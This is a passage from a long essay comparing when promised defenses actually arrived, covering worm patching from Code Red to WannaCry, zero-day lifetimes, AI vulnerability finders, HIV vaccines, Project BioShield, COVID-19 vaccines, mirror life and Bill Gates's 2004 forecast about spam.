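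They also measured how fast people patched their machines. Each day from 24 July to 28 August, they tested a random 10,000 of the infected addresses to see whether the computers there were still vulnerable. Code Red was widely reported and was programmed to stay dormant until 1 August, so the date of its return was public knowledge. Even so, the patched share grew by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again. By mid-August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

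Slammer, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It spread far faster than Code Red because it fitted into a single small packet and didn't have to wait for a reply from each address it tried. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected machines and estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Airlines canceled flights and cash machines failed, although the worm did nothing except send out copies of itself.

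| Attack | Patch available | Attack date | Gap | Reach | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 days | 359,000 computers | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 6 months | at least 75,000 computers | 8.5 seconds |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 2 months | 81 health service organizations in England, among many other victims | – |

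*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the worm would need about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes, to spread from one machine to 75,000. It slowed down after about three minutes because it had clogged the networks it was using. A faster cure could not have helped, because even if IBM's laboratory had worked perfectly, it would still have been writing a signature when the worm had finished spreading. Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and many were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. The blocking relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections.

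Code Red spread slowly enough for a five-minute cure to arrive in time, but the immune system was still a poor match for it. The worm stayed only in the computer's memory, so a scanner that checked files had no infected file to find. Restarting the machine removed the worm, but the machine could be reinfected within minutes.

A patch that would have stopped Slammer had been available for six months. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) notes that Microsoft had labeled it "critical". Jason Healey, now a cybersecurity scholar at Columbia University, was then on the security team of an investment bank that had not installed the patch everywhere. He recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) that the bank disconnected from the internet for a week to patch its systems, which cost it millions of dollars. As with the phf flaw of 1996, a fix existed but had not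 been installed everywhere, but this time the attack spread too fast for defenders to catch up once it had begun.

### What reduced the worms

Microsoft responded by stopping work on new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees to write secure software. Its most important product for this purpose was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004. It had three relevant features:

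- It turned on a firewall by default, so that a computer ignored most unsolicited connections from the internet.
- It added memory protection, which US-CERT's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) describes as helping to prevent attackers from executing code. Worms such as Code Red worked by sending a program more data than it had room for, so that part of the data ended up running as instructions.
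- It improved automatic updating and pressed users to switch it on.

A firewall can stop a worm that appeared a minute ago because it doesn't rely on information about that particular worm. It also required no decision from the desktop users who had never heard of the software that Code Red attacked.

Microsoft (2005) reported that it had distributed more than 218 million copies of the service pack in eleven months, and that its users were 13 to 15 times less likely to have some of the most common malicious software than users of earlier versions of XP. These are the company's own figures, and people who install service packs promptly are probably more careful in other ways. eWeek cites a Microsoft count from March 2006 in which 3% of malware removals took place on computers with the service pack and 63% on older versions of XP. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many computers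 ran each version, but by then the service pack was very common.

After the Sasser worm of May 2004, a year passed without a major network worm. Naraine (2005), in *Sasser*, asked several people why. Debby Fry Wilson of Microsoft credited the firewall, automatic updates and wider use of current antivirus software. Marc Maiffret of eEye said Microsoft had nothing to do with it. He thought nobody had bothered to write a worm, because worms make people patch and criminals prefer victims who haven't patched. The two explanations are plausible and compatible. Criminals did turn to quieter attacks that made money. But the difference in infection rates between old and new versions of XP is too large to come from motives alone, since the same criminals were attacking both.

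It is also unclear how much credit patching deserves. eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* argued that users still resisted updates and that firewalls mattered more, including the simple routers many people had bought to share a home connection. The article concerned a newly patched Windows flaw, and a firewall would also block attacks on it. In late 2008 the Conficker worm used that flaw to infect millions of computers anyway, partly because a firewall at the edge of an office network does little once a worm is inside.

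The defense against network worms rates as *late*. It reached most home computers around 2005, four years after Code Red and seventeen years after the 1988 worm. According to Healey, the worms and viruses of 1999 to 2004 cost over $250 billion in today's money.

### WannaCry and the unpatched remainder

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to restore them. It was the largest cyberattack the National Health Service (NHS) in England had suffered, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) examined the damage.

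In 2014 the government told NHS hospital trusts to have plans for moving off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. Microsoft released the relevant patch in March 2017, and the NHS's own technology agency sent out critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to install it. Silicon Republic's *WannaCry ransomware attack on NHS was easily preventable* reports that the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether organizations had followed such advice. WannaCry affected 81 NHS organizations. All the organizations it infected were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, but better management of their internet-facing firewalls would still have protected them.

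Thirteen years after Microsoft made firewalls and automatic updates standard, enough computers remained unpatched for a worm to disrupt a national health service. Hospitals have better reasons than most organizations to delay updates, because a scanner or laboratory instrument may depend on an old version of Windows, and an update that breaks it can also harm patients. Only the organizations that had installed the March patch had acted in time.

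### How long flaws stay open

A patch was available before all three of these attacks. Sometimes attackers find a flaw before the vendor knows about it, called a zero-day vulnerability, and there is no patch to install.

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It*, studied these attacks after the fact by searching Symantec's records from customers' computers for the first appearance of malicious files known to exploit particular flaws. If a file had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw, it must have been a zero-day attack. Their follow-up article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), reports 18 such flaws, 11 of them not previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and some lasted two and a half years. These figures probably understate the problem, because the method can only find attacks whose files somebody later recognized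 as malicious.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the research organization RAND, draws on a rarer kind of evidence, a private group's stock of exploits from 2002 to 2016. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the exploits and the flaws they used survived for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

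These figures are close to what a constant rate of discovery would produce. If each flaw has about a one in seven chance of being discovered in any year, flaws last 6.9 years on average, a quarter are found within 2.0 years, and a quarter survive beyond 9.6. A flaw that had gone unnoticed for five years was therefore about as likely to survive the next year as a new one. The flaws lasted so long because there were many of them and few people looking. A sharp rise in the number of capable searchers would shorten the flaws' lives, whoever the searchers worked for.

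Once a flaw is public, defenders have to install the patch before attackers learn to exploit it. Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and the first confirmed attack has fallen from about ten months to three hours in five years, and that organizations take 243 days on average to patch. The three hours and the 243 days are not quite comparable, because the first attack may hit only one victim and most organizations install urgent patches sooner than minor ones. But three hours is too short for a company to test a patch, let alone install it on thousands of machines.

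Many companies don't even aim to patch quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They call companies that neglect updates "trailing-edge organizations" and suggest that this neglect has been fairly rational. There were too few skilled attackers to target every vulnerable company, so one with little to steal could expect to be left alone. They argue that AI removes this protection by making attacks cheap enough to be worth launching against almost anybody.

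### The bet on AI defenders

Defenders now hope to use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. Software has a finite number of flaws, so in principle defenders could fix them all.

The US defense research agency DARPA has held two contests to encourage this. Mayhem, the program that won its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, had earlier found nearly 14,000 distinct vulnerabilities in a popular version of Linux and picked out 250 that were new and most urgent. In August 2025 DARPA announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which the finalists' systems had to work without human help on widely used open-source software. They found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, patched 43 of them, and found 18 real flaws as well. The contest showed that AI systems can both find flaws and write patches, but it did not test whether anyone would install the patches.

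AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers selected defenders early access to models that are especially good at finding vulnerabilities. How much this helps depends on how long organizations take to install patches. If the average is 243 days, a lead of less than eight months will run out while many of them are still exposed.

Patches can also help attackers. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, an attacker can work out what the patch fixed and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to take time and skill. Murphy and Stone cite an earlier RAND estimate of about three weeks to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. According to Healey, Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview could produce eight different exploits from known vulnerabilities within a few hours, for well under $20,000. So when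 an AI defender finds and fixes a flaw, users who install the patch promptly are safer, but those who delay may be in more danger than before.

Healey expects AI defenses to benefit mainly the "security one percent" with large budgets and the customers of big technology platforms that can patch for them. Industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers mostly fall outside both groups. He thinks defenders may eventually win, once people have found most of the old flaws and repaired or replaced the software, but that the years before then will be very bad.

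It is not yet clear whether relying on AI defenders will work. AI has already made it faster to find flaws and write patches, but also to write exploits. It has done much less to shorten the 243 days, which are mostly due to testing, approvals, maintenance schedules and forgotten machines.

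## Vaccines and drugs promised before the next outbreak, 1984 to 2026

Cryptographers and software companies usually had a working fix long before most people installed it. Health officials, by contrast, have promised vaccines and drugs without knowing how long the research would take or whether it could succeed.

### The HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus now known as HIV. In the text of the announcement, which an official in her department sent to colleagues (McGinnis, 1984), Heckler hoped that a blood test would be widely available within about six months and that a vaccine would be "ready for testing in about two years". Scientists at the press conference estimated two or three years for the vaccine, according to the Associated Press's *AP WAS THERE*.

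People have since remembered Heckler's forecast as bolder than it was. In a timeline from the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, she hopes for a vaccine "produced within two years". Her actual forecast, of a blood test and a vaccine ready for testing, was nearly right. US regulators licensed a blood test after about ten months, and the first human trial of an HIV vaccine began in 1987, according to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*. The mistake, which many scientists shared, was to expect that a vaccine ready for testing would soon lead to one that worked. The science journalist Judith Randal was more skeptical in a column for MIT Technology Review.

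The optimists had a good precedent in a hepatitis B vaccine that regulators licensed in 1986. Researchers had made it by engineering yeast to produce a harmless protein from the virus's surface. HIV researchers copied the method with proteins from HIV's outer envelope, as *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* recounts, but HIV turned out to be a much harder target.

Most vaccines imitate a natural infection, because people who recover from a disease such as measles are usually immune afterwards. But hardly anybody recovers from HIV. According to *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?*, the body's response to the virus can't prevent a second infection and does little to slow the disease. HIV vaccine researchers therefore have to produce immunity that they can't copy from recovered patients.

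HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, where they can stay for life. A vaccine made from weakened live virus, like the measles vaccine, is therefore too dangerous to use, because it might cause a permanent infection. For the same reason, antibodies have to stop the virus within days, before it establishes itself.

HIV mutates quickly too. Two viruses of the same subtype can differ in up to 15% of their genetic code, and viruses of different subtypes in up to 40%, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. Antibodies against one strain often miss others. Within a single patient, mutants that escape the patient's antibodies keep replacing those that don't. For a vaccine designer, this is much like facing an adaptive attacker, although nobody directs the process.

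| Trial | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | North America and Europe, 1998–2003 | No protection |
| VAX003 | Thailand, 1999–2003 | No protection |
| STEP | Mainly the Americas, 2004–2007 | No protection, and more infections among some vaccinated men |
| RV144 | Thailand, 2003–2009 | 51 infections with the vaccine, 74 with placebo |
| HVTN 702 | South Africa, 2016–2020 | 138 infections with the vaccine, 133 with placebo |
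| Mosaico | Americas and Europe, 2019–2023 | No protection |
| PrEPVacc | Eastern and southern Africa, 2020–2023 | No protection |

VaxGen, a small company, supplied the vaccine for the first two trials. About 5,400 people took part in one of them, VAX004, and the infection rates in the vaccine and placebo groups were essentially the same, according to *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research*. The vaccine produced antibodies, but most could not neutralize the virus.

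RV144 is the only trial in the table with a positive result. More than 16,000 people in Thailand took part, and the vaccine appeared to cut infections by 31%, but so few participants were infected that the result was only just statistically significant. HVTN 702 tested an adapted version of the vaccine in South Africa and found no benefit, so the 31% may have been partly luck, or may have depended on the strains and risks in Thailand.

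Other defenses did arrive. The first HIV drug, AZT, came in 1987, and from 1996 doctors could combine several drugs to suppress the virus indefinitely. People whose treatment suppresses the virus also don't pass HIV on through sex. In 2012 US regulators approved a daily pill that prevents infection.

In June 2025 US regulators approved lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug injected every six months. It disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who took a daily pill. In 1984 no one could reasonably have hoped for a vaccine that protected people this well, although lenacapavir's protection wears off if the injections stop.

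The HIV vaccine counts as *never arrived* and HIV treatment as *late*. UNAIDS, the United Nations program on AIDS, first counted more than half of infected people as being on treatment in 2016, 20 years after the drug combinations appeared. It estimates that about 44 million people have died of AIDS-related illnesses since the epidemic began. Betting on some kind of defense would have turned out better than betting on a vaccine, but would still have meant waiting decades.

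### Project BioShield

VaxGen began developing an anthrax vaccine for the US government while its HIV trials were still under way. Letters containing anthrax spores had killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies had little reason to develop these products, because almost nobody would buy them in a normal year.

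The Project BioShield Act of 2004 let the government promise to buy a product years before it was ready. A company received most of the money only if it delivered the product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the first ten years.

In November 2004 VaxGen won the first contract, to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. The existing vaccine took six doses over 18 months, and officials wanted one that took three at most. But in December 2006 regulators refused to let VaxGen start a clinical trial because the vaccine was unstable, and the government canceled the contract (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006).

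The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, investigated the failure. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), officials had been 80 to 90% confident that VaxGen would succeed. One failure doesn't disprove that forecast, but the officials had based it on their own impressions, without any objective measure of the vaccine's progress. The contract called for the first 25 million doses within two years, which GAO thought unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. VaxGen's managers told GAO that they had signed the contract knowing their chances were limited.

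While it waited, the government bought about 10 million doses of the old vaccine as a stopgap. VaxGen complained that this raised the standard its own product had to meet. The complaint is plausible, because the law permits emergency use of an unlicensed product only when no adequate licensed alternative is available. The purchase was still sensible, because VaxGen's vaccine never became available.

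Congress later took back or redirected $2.291 billion of the original fund, about 41%. Much of that money went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in December 2006 to help companies through the middle stages of development. VaxGen had needed that kind of help. By 2014 BioShield had awarded contracts for 12 products, and it later funded many more.

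The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that now runs BioShield, published its latest count in April 2026. Its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) reports that BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007, and that 27 of them have reached the national stockpile or a reserve that the manufacturer keeps for the government. A performance table in the same document gives 34 instead of 27, without explaining the difference.

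The products include drugs for radiation sickness, a botulism antitoxin, and smallpox vaccines and antivirals that doctors also used in the recent mpox outbreak. ASPR's *Project BioShield* (2024) lists Cyfendus, an improved form of the old anthrax vaccine. Regulators licensed it in 2023, nearly 19 years after VaxGen signed its contract. VaxGen's type of vaccine has never reached the market.

Large gaps remain. The only licensed vaccine and treatments for Ebola work against one species of the virus, Zaire, and no vaccine or treatment is licensed for the related Marburg virus. In July 2026, during an outbreak of another Ebola species, Bundibugyo, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) still listed countermeasures against it as something for BARDA to begin developing "as needed".

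Unlike a cipher, a stockpile also has to be bought again as its contents expire. BioShield pays for the first purchase, and the stockpile's ordinary budget is supposed to pay for later ones. Two products moved to the ordinary budget in 2025, and up to eleven more are due to move by 2029. ASPR warns that products without other customers may disappear if the money runs short. It estimates that the government's whole countermeasures effort needs $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, twice what it would receive if budgets stayed level. The agencies made that estimate without weighing other uses for the money, so some shortfall was almost certain.

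BioShield scores *partly in time*. The United States now holds useful stocks against smallpox, anthrax and several other threats, and no large attack has tested them. But the 2001 anthrax attack came before the program, and people in outbreaks of Marburg or the less common Ebola species have had no licensed vaccine.

### COVID-19

In 2017 governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to develop vaccines for diseases that might cause the next epidemic. A year later the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X", an unknown future disease, to its list of research priorities. Both organizations were counting on scientists to produce a vaccine quickly once they identified the disease.

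Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the US company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The table gives times in days from the publication of the sequence.

| Step | Moderna | BioNTech and Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| First injection in a human trial | 16 March 2020 (day 65) | 23 April 2020 (day 103) |
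| Start of the main efficacy trial | 27 July (day 198) | 27 July (day 198) |
| First results on protection | 16 November (day 310) | 9 November (day 303) |
| First authorization | 18 December (day 342) | 2 December (day 326) |

Before 2020, no vaccine had gone from development to approval in less than four years, according to GloPID-R's *The need for speed*. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days only because other researchers had spent many years on the underlying problems.

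Both companies used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine instructs a person's cells to make a protein from the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. To target a different virus, the manufacturer changes the instructions and keeps most of the production process. Early versions provoked harmful inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of the molecule's building blocks largely prevented this, and other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells.

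Scientists also knew which protein to choose. Coronaviruses enter cells with a "spike" protein that changes shape easily, and antibodies against the wrong shape work less well. By 2017, researchers studying the spike of MERS, another coronavirus that had appeared in 2012, had found that two small changes would lock the protein in the right shape. Both companies' vaccines used the same two changes.

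This was partly luck. If the new virus had belonged to a little-studied family, nobody could have settled on a vaccine design in two days. COVID-19 was also a far easier target than HIV, because most people's immune systems clear the virus without help.

Even so, the vaccine came too late for many people. By the first authorization, the world had recorded more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* notes that the true figures were probably higher. Lockdowns, masks and testing were expensive, but in many countries they kept infections down until vaccines arrived.

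In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented between December 2020 and December 2021. They fitted an epidemic model to death records from 185 countries, then reran it without vaccines. Their estimate was 14.4 million using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million using all deaths above the normal number, which include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

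The larger figure is 63% of the 31.4 million deaths the model predicts for that year without vaccines. It is probably somewhat too high, because the model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would have kept up their precautions for longer. But even half the estimate would make this by far the most successful of the medical bets.

The COVID-19 pandemic still caused an estimated 11.6 million deaths in a year when vaccines existed. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and at the end of 2021 only about one in ten people in Africa had completed a first course. The virus also kept changing, and protection against infection faded, although protection against death lasted much better.

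COVID-19 vaccines score *partly in time*. They came after the attack date, but early enough to prevent a large share of the deaths.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 governments and drug companies adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having accurate tests, a first treatment and a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a vaccine on that schedule would have been available in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million COVID-19 cases.

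Under the Mission, a vaccine is "available" on day 100 if it has emergency authorization and is ready for large-scale production. People would still have to make and deliver billions of doses, so the 100 days do not include the deployment lag.

The schedule also leaves no room for the kind of trial that companies ran in 2020. BioNTech and Pfizer's main trial took 105 days to produce its first results. CEPI has proposed improvements in five areas:

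- Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each important virus family in advance, so that they only had to adapt one to the new virus.
- Hospitals and clinics would belong to standing trial networks, with staff and procedures already in place.
- Researchers would learn which signs in the blood predict protection. Regulators could then authorize a vaccine from blood tests on a small group, without waiting for enough people in a large trial to fall ill.
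- Factories would be ready to switch to a new vaccine and produce the first batches at once.
- Better surveillance would detect an outbreak sooner, when fewer people were infected.

Developing prototype vaccines in advance and authorizing vaccines on early evidence would save the most time before authorization, but they also carry the most risk. A prototype helps only if the next virus resembles one that somebody has prepared for. Early authorization means giving a vaccine to many people before anyone has directly measured how well it works, and a small trial might miss a rare side effect.

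The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) found that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Since the previous year's assessment, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases the report tracks had moved to a later stage of human testing. Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18% in 2024, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29%. Drug development is in a worse state. The head of a nonprofit drug developer called the pipeline of treatments "particularly dire" in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), which accompanied the report.

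Funding tends to follow outbreaks. The world spent about $50 million in 2024 on research into H5N1 bird flu, which had infected American cattle and some people. That is about what it had spent on SARS and MERS research before COVID-19. However, spending on technologies that could work against many diseases, such as mRNA, rose by 21% in 2024.

In August 2025 BARDA canceled 22 mRNA projects, including an inhaled powder vaccine and a flu treatment that used a related technique. Officials put the value at $500 million, though the Secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid, so the actual loss may be smaller. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and said the department would favor other kinds of vaccine. He was partly right, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months.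 But the vaccines' main benefit was preventing deaths, and the ease of redesigning them matters most in a new pandemic.

The United States still pays for older kinds of flu vaccine. ASPR aims to have enough active ingredient for 660 million doses within six months after manufacturers receive the starting virus. That supply could be valuable in a flu pandemic but would help much less if the next threat came from another virus family.

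The simple model of a race between invention and attack gives the defense a constant chance of being invented each year, but the cancellations show that this chance depends on continued funding. Governments spend most just after an outbreak and lose interest during the quiet years, when researchers have the most time to prepare. A planner who relies on a defense ten years away is also relying on several future governments to keep funding it. The US government was the largest funder for most of the diseases the Secretariat tracks, so one change in US policy could delay many defenses at once.

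The 100 Days Mission is *still open*, because no new pandemic has tested it.

### Mirror life and the case against betting

Unlike natural viruses, some threats will exist only if people build them, so another option is not to build them.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists made this argument about mirror life in the journal *Science*. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Some members, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell.

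In the 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life", a group of scientists warned that the natural defenses of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which could then cause deadly infections and spread widely. They doubted that countermeasures would be enough, because doctors might treat some patients but nobody could treat every crop and wild animal. They concluded that mirror bacteria should not be created unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria were safe.

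A release might also be impossible to reverse. A company that fails to stop a computer worm in time can clean its machines and try again, but if mirror bacteria established themselves in soil and oceans, there might be no second attempt, so even a good chance of having a defense ready would not be enough. The scientists would also give up fairly little by abstaining, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living mirror organism.

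Later policy work has mostly supported this position. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises US policymakers to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies", meaning a limited backup. RAND, which published the study, argues that prevention is the only reliable defense because knowledge of how to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed.

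Institutions have disagreed about how firmly to prohibit mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a statement from a 2025 conference on biotechnology at Asilomar, California, opposed creating it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it, somewhat as AI companies do when they tie safeguards to capability thresholds. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UK's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that others could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was disappointed that no moratorium had followed immediately.

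Some chemists who work with mirror-image molecules consider a complete mirror cell a distant prospect and worry instead that broad restrictions would hold back useful drug research. The 2024 group did not want to stop that research either, so the dispute is over which steps toward a mirror cell to restrict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and discussing further which enabling technologies governments should regulate. Voluntary commitments leave room for research and for changes of mind, but they do not bind scientists or funders who decline to make them.

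Mirror life has no score because its critics chose not to count on future defenses. In the terms of NIST's patching manual, they chose to avoid the risk instead of accepting it. Avoiding it works only as long as everyone able to build a mirror organism also chooses not to.

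## The promise to end spam, 2004 to 2026

The scientists who warned about mirror life could recommend never building it, but email users could not simply block all messages from strangers, because an address that strangers can't write to is of little use. Spammers, like virus writers, also change their methods as soon as a defense begins to work. Even so, in January 2004 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, gave a date by which spam would be solved.

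### The forecast at Davos

"Two years from now, spam will be solved," Gates told a small group at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, according to CBS News' *Gates*. Spam made up about 60% of email at the time. Gates described three ways to make sending it expensive:

- **Puzzles for people.** The sender would solve a puzzle that was easy for a human and hard for a program.
- **Puzzles for computers.** The sender's computer would do a short calculation for each message. Someone writing a few emails would hardly notice, but someone sending millions would need far more computers.
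- **Payment.** Anyone writing to a stranger would put a small sum at risk. The recipient could collect it if the message was spam and waive it if the stranger turned out to be a long-lost relative.

Gates expected payment to work best in the long run. He had less confidence in filters, which sort mail by its content. The Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years* reported that filters would not be the "magic solution" because spammers were already adding random words and replacing text with pictures.

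Meanwhile, email providers kept accepting free mail from unidentified senders, so they were relying on a defense that nobody had yet deployed widely.

### Puzzles for people

Companies that send a lot of legitimate email, such as receipts and newsletters, did not want to employ people to solve puzzles. The analyst Chenxi Wang told Prince (*Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, 2009) that these companies had enough influence to keep the industry from adopting the idea.

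Puzzles did become a common step in opening a webmail account. Spammers got past them by using image-recognition software or getting people to solve them, and could then send mail from accounts at respectable providers. By 2010, according to SC Magazine, spammers' software could solve almost all the puzzles, often faster than a person could.

### Puzzles for computers

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed computational postage in 1992. In the best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and hashes the result. It keeps changing the number until the hash begins with enough zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the sender's average work, while the recipient can check the answer with a single hash.

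The difficulty is choosing how hard to make the puzzle. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, worked it out in 2004 for spammers who use other people's hijacked computers:

1. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam down to 1% of that number, the puzzle must limit spammers to 250 million messages a day.
2. Suppose that spammers control a million hijacked computers. Each may then send only 250 messages a day.
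3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take 86,400 ÷ 250 ≈ 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.
4. An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. The limit for spammers is therefore only about four times ordinary use.

Laurie and Clayton found from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider that 1.56% sent more than four times the average number of emails in a day. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switch on their computer just before they write, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night. Depending on how strict the limit was, 5 to 13% of customers would have had mail delayed.

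They also considered spammers who buy their own computers. A puzzle that took about 43 seconds to solve would make most spam unprofitable, but spammers would buy machines that solved puzzles up to four times as fast as other people's. That left a margin of only about a factor of eight between ordinary use and spam.

These numbers depend heavily on the target. The best filters of the time already held spam to about 6% of legitimate mail. A puzzle that only matched the filters would have taken about 58 seconds. Far fewer people would have minded that, but there would have been little reason to rebuild the email system. Faster computers would not have helped either, since spammers would have hijacked those too.

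Back objected that senders could be required to do proof of work only when they first wrote to somebody. Laurie agreed that this might change the calculations but said it would bring many complications (*3. Proof-of-work analysis*, 2004). According to CircleID, Dwork herself later accepted that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

Microsoft could have reduced the number of hijacked machines, most of which ran Windows. But it refused to let people with pirated copies install Service Pack 2, the update that turned on the Windows firewall. In Salon's *How Microsoft is losing the war on spam* (2005), the anti-spam researcher John Levine argued that this mainly hurt other people, because the owner of a hijacked computer suffers much less than everyone who receives its spam.

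### Payment

Charging senders for email failed because nobody could collect the money. A spammer using hijacked computers in several countries is hard to identify, let alone bill, and the charge might have gone to the owners of those computers instead. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, the security executive Scott Chasin said that email would need a reliable way to identify senders before anyone could charge them.

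In 2006 AOL, then a large email provider, tried a voluntary fee for senders. Businesses could pay $2 to $3 per 1,000 messages to have their mail certified, according to a chronology by CAUCE, an anti-spam group. Critics called the fee a tax on honest senders, and a California Senate committee was surprised to learn that the company behind the system had not designed it to stop spam.

The price of 0.2 to 0.3 cents per message would have been high enough to deter spammers if they had been forced to pay it, since Laurie and Clayton put the going rate for sending spam at about 0.005 cents.

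### Bayesian filters

The most successful defense was filtering, which Gates had played down. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham had published *A Plan for Spam*, which describes a simple way for a filter to learn from a user's own mail. The program counts how often each word appears in a collection of spam and in a collection of legitimate mail. It counts every legitimate appearance twice, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement.

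Suppose each collection has 4,000 messages, and a word appears 180 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Doubling the 10 gives 20, so the word's spam probability is 180/(180 + 20) = 0.9.

The filter then combines the evidence from several words. For two words with spam probabilities p and q, Bayes' rule gives

P(spam) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the result is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 97%. The formula assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that the words provide independent evidence. The second assumption is often false, since words like "click" and "here" tend to appear together, but the method still works well.

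Innocent words lower a message's combined spam probability. If the same message contains a word with a spam probability of 0.1, the combined probability falls to 80%, and a second such word lowers it to 31%. Graham's filter used the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and treated a message as spam if the combined probability was above 90%. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

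Spammers could attack the filter by adding innocent words, but which words counted as innocent varied by user. Graham, who wrote about the programming language Lisp, found that "Lisp" worked almost like a password for reaching him. The filter also learned from new spam. If spammers misspelled a word to disguise it, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, since nobody else wrote it that way.

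Image spam was harder to block. By late 2006, it made up 25 to 45% of all spam, according to EDUCAUSE's *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself*, and text-only filters could not detect the words in the images. Gates had been right about that weakness, but filters improved.

### Large providers and sender authentication

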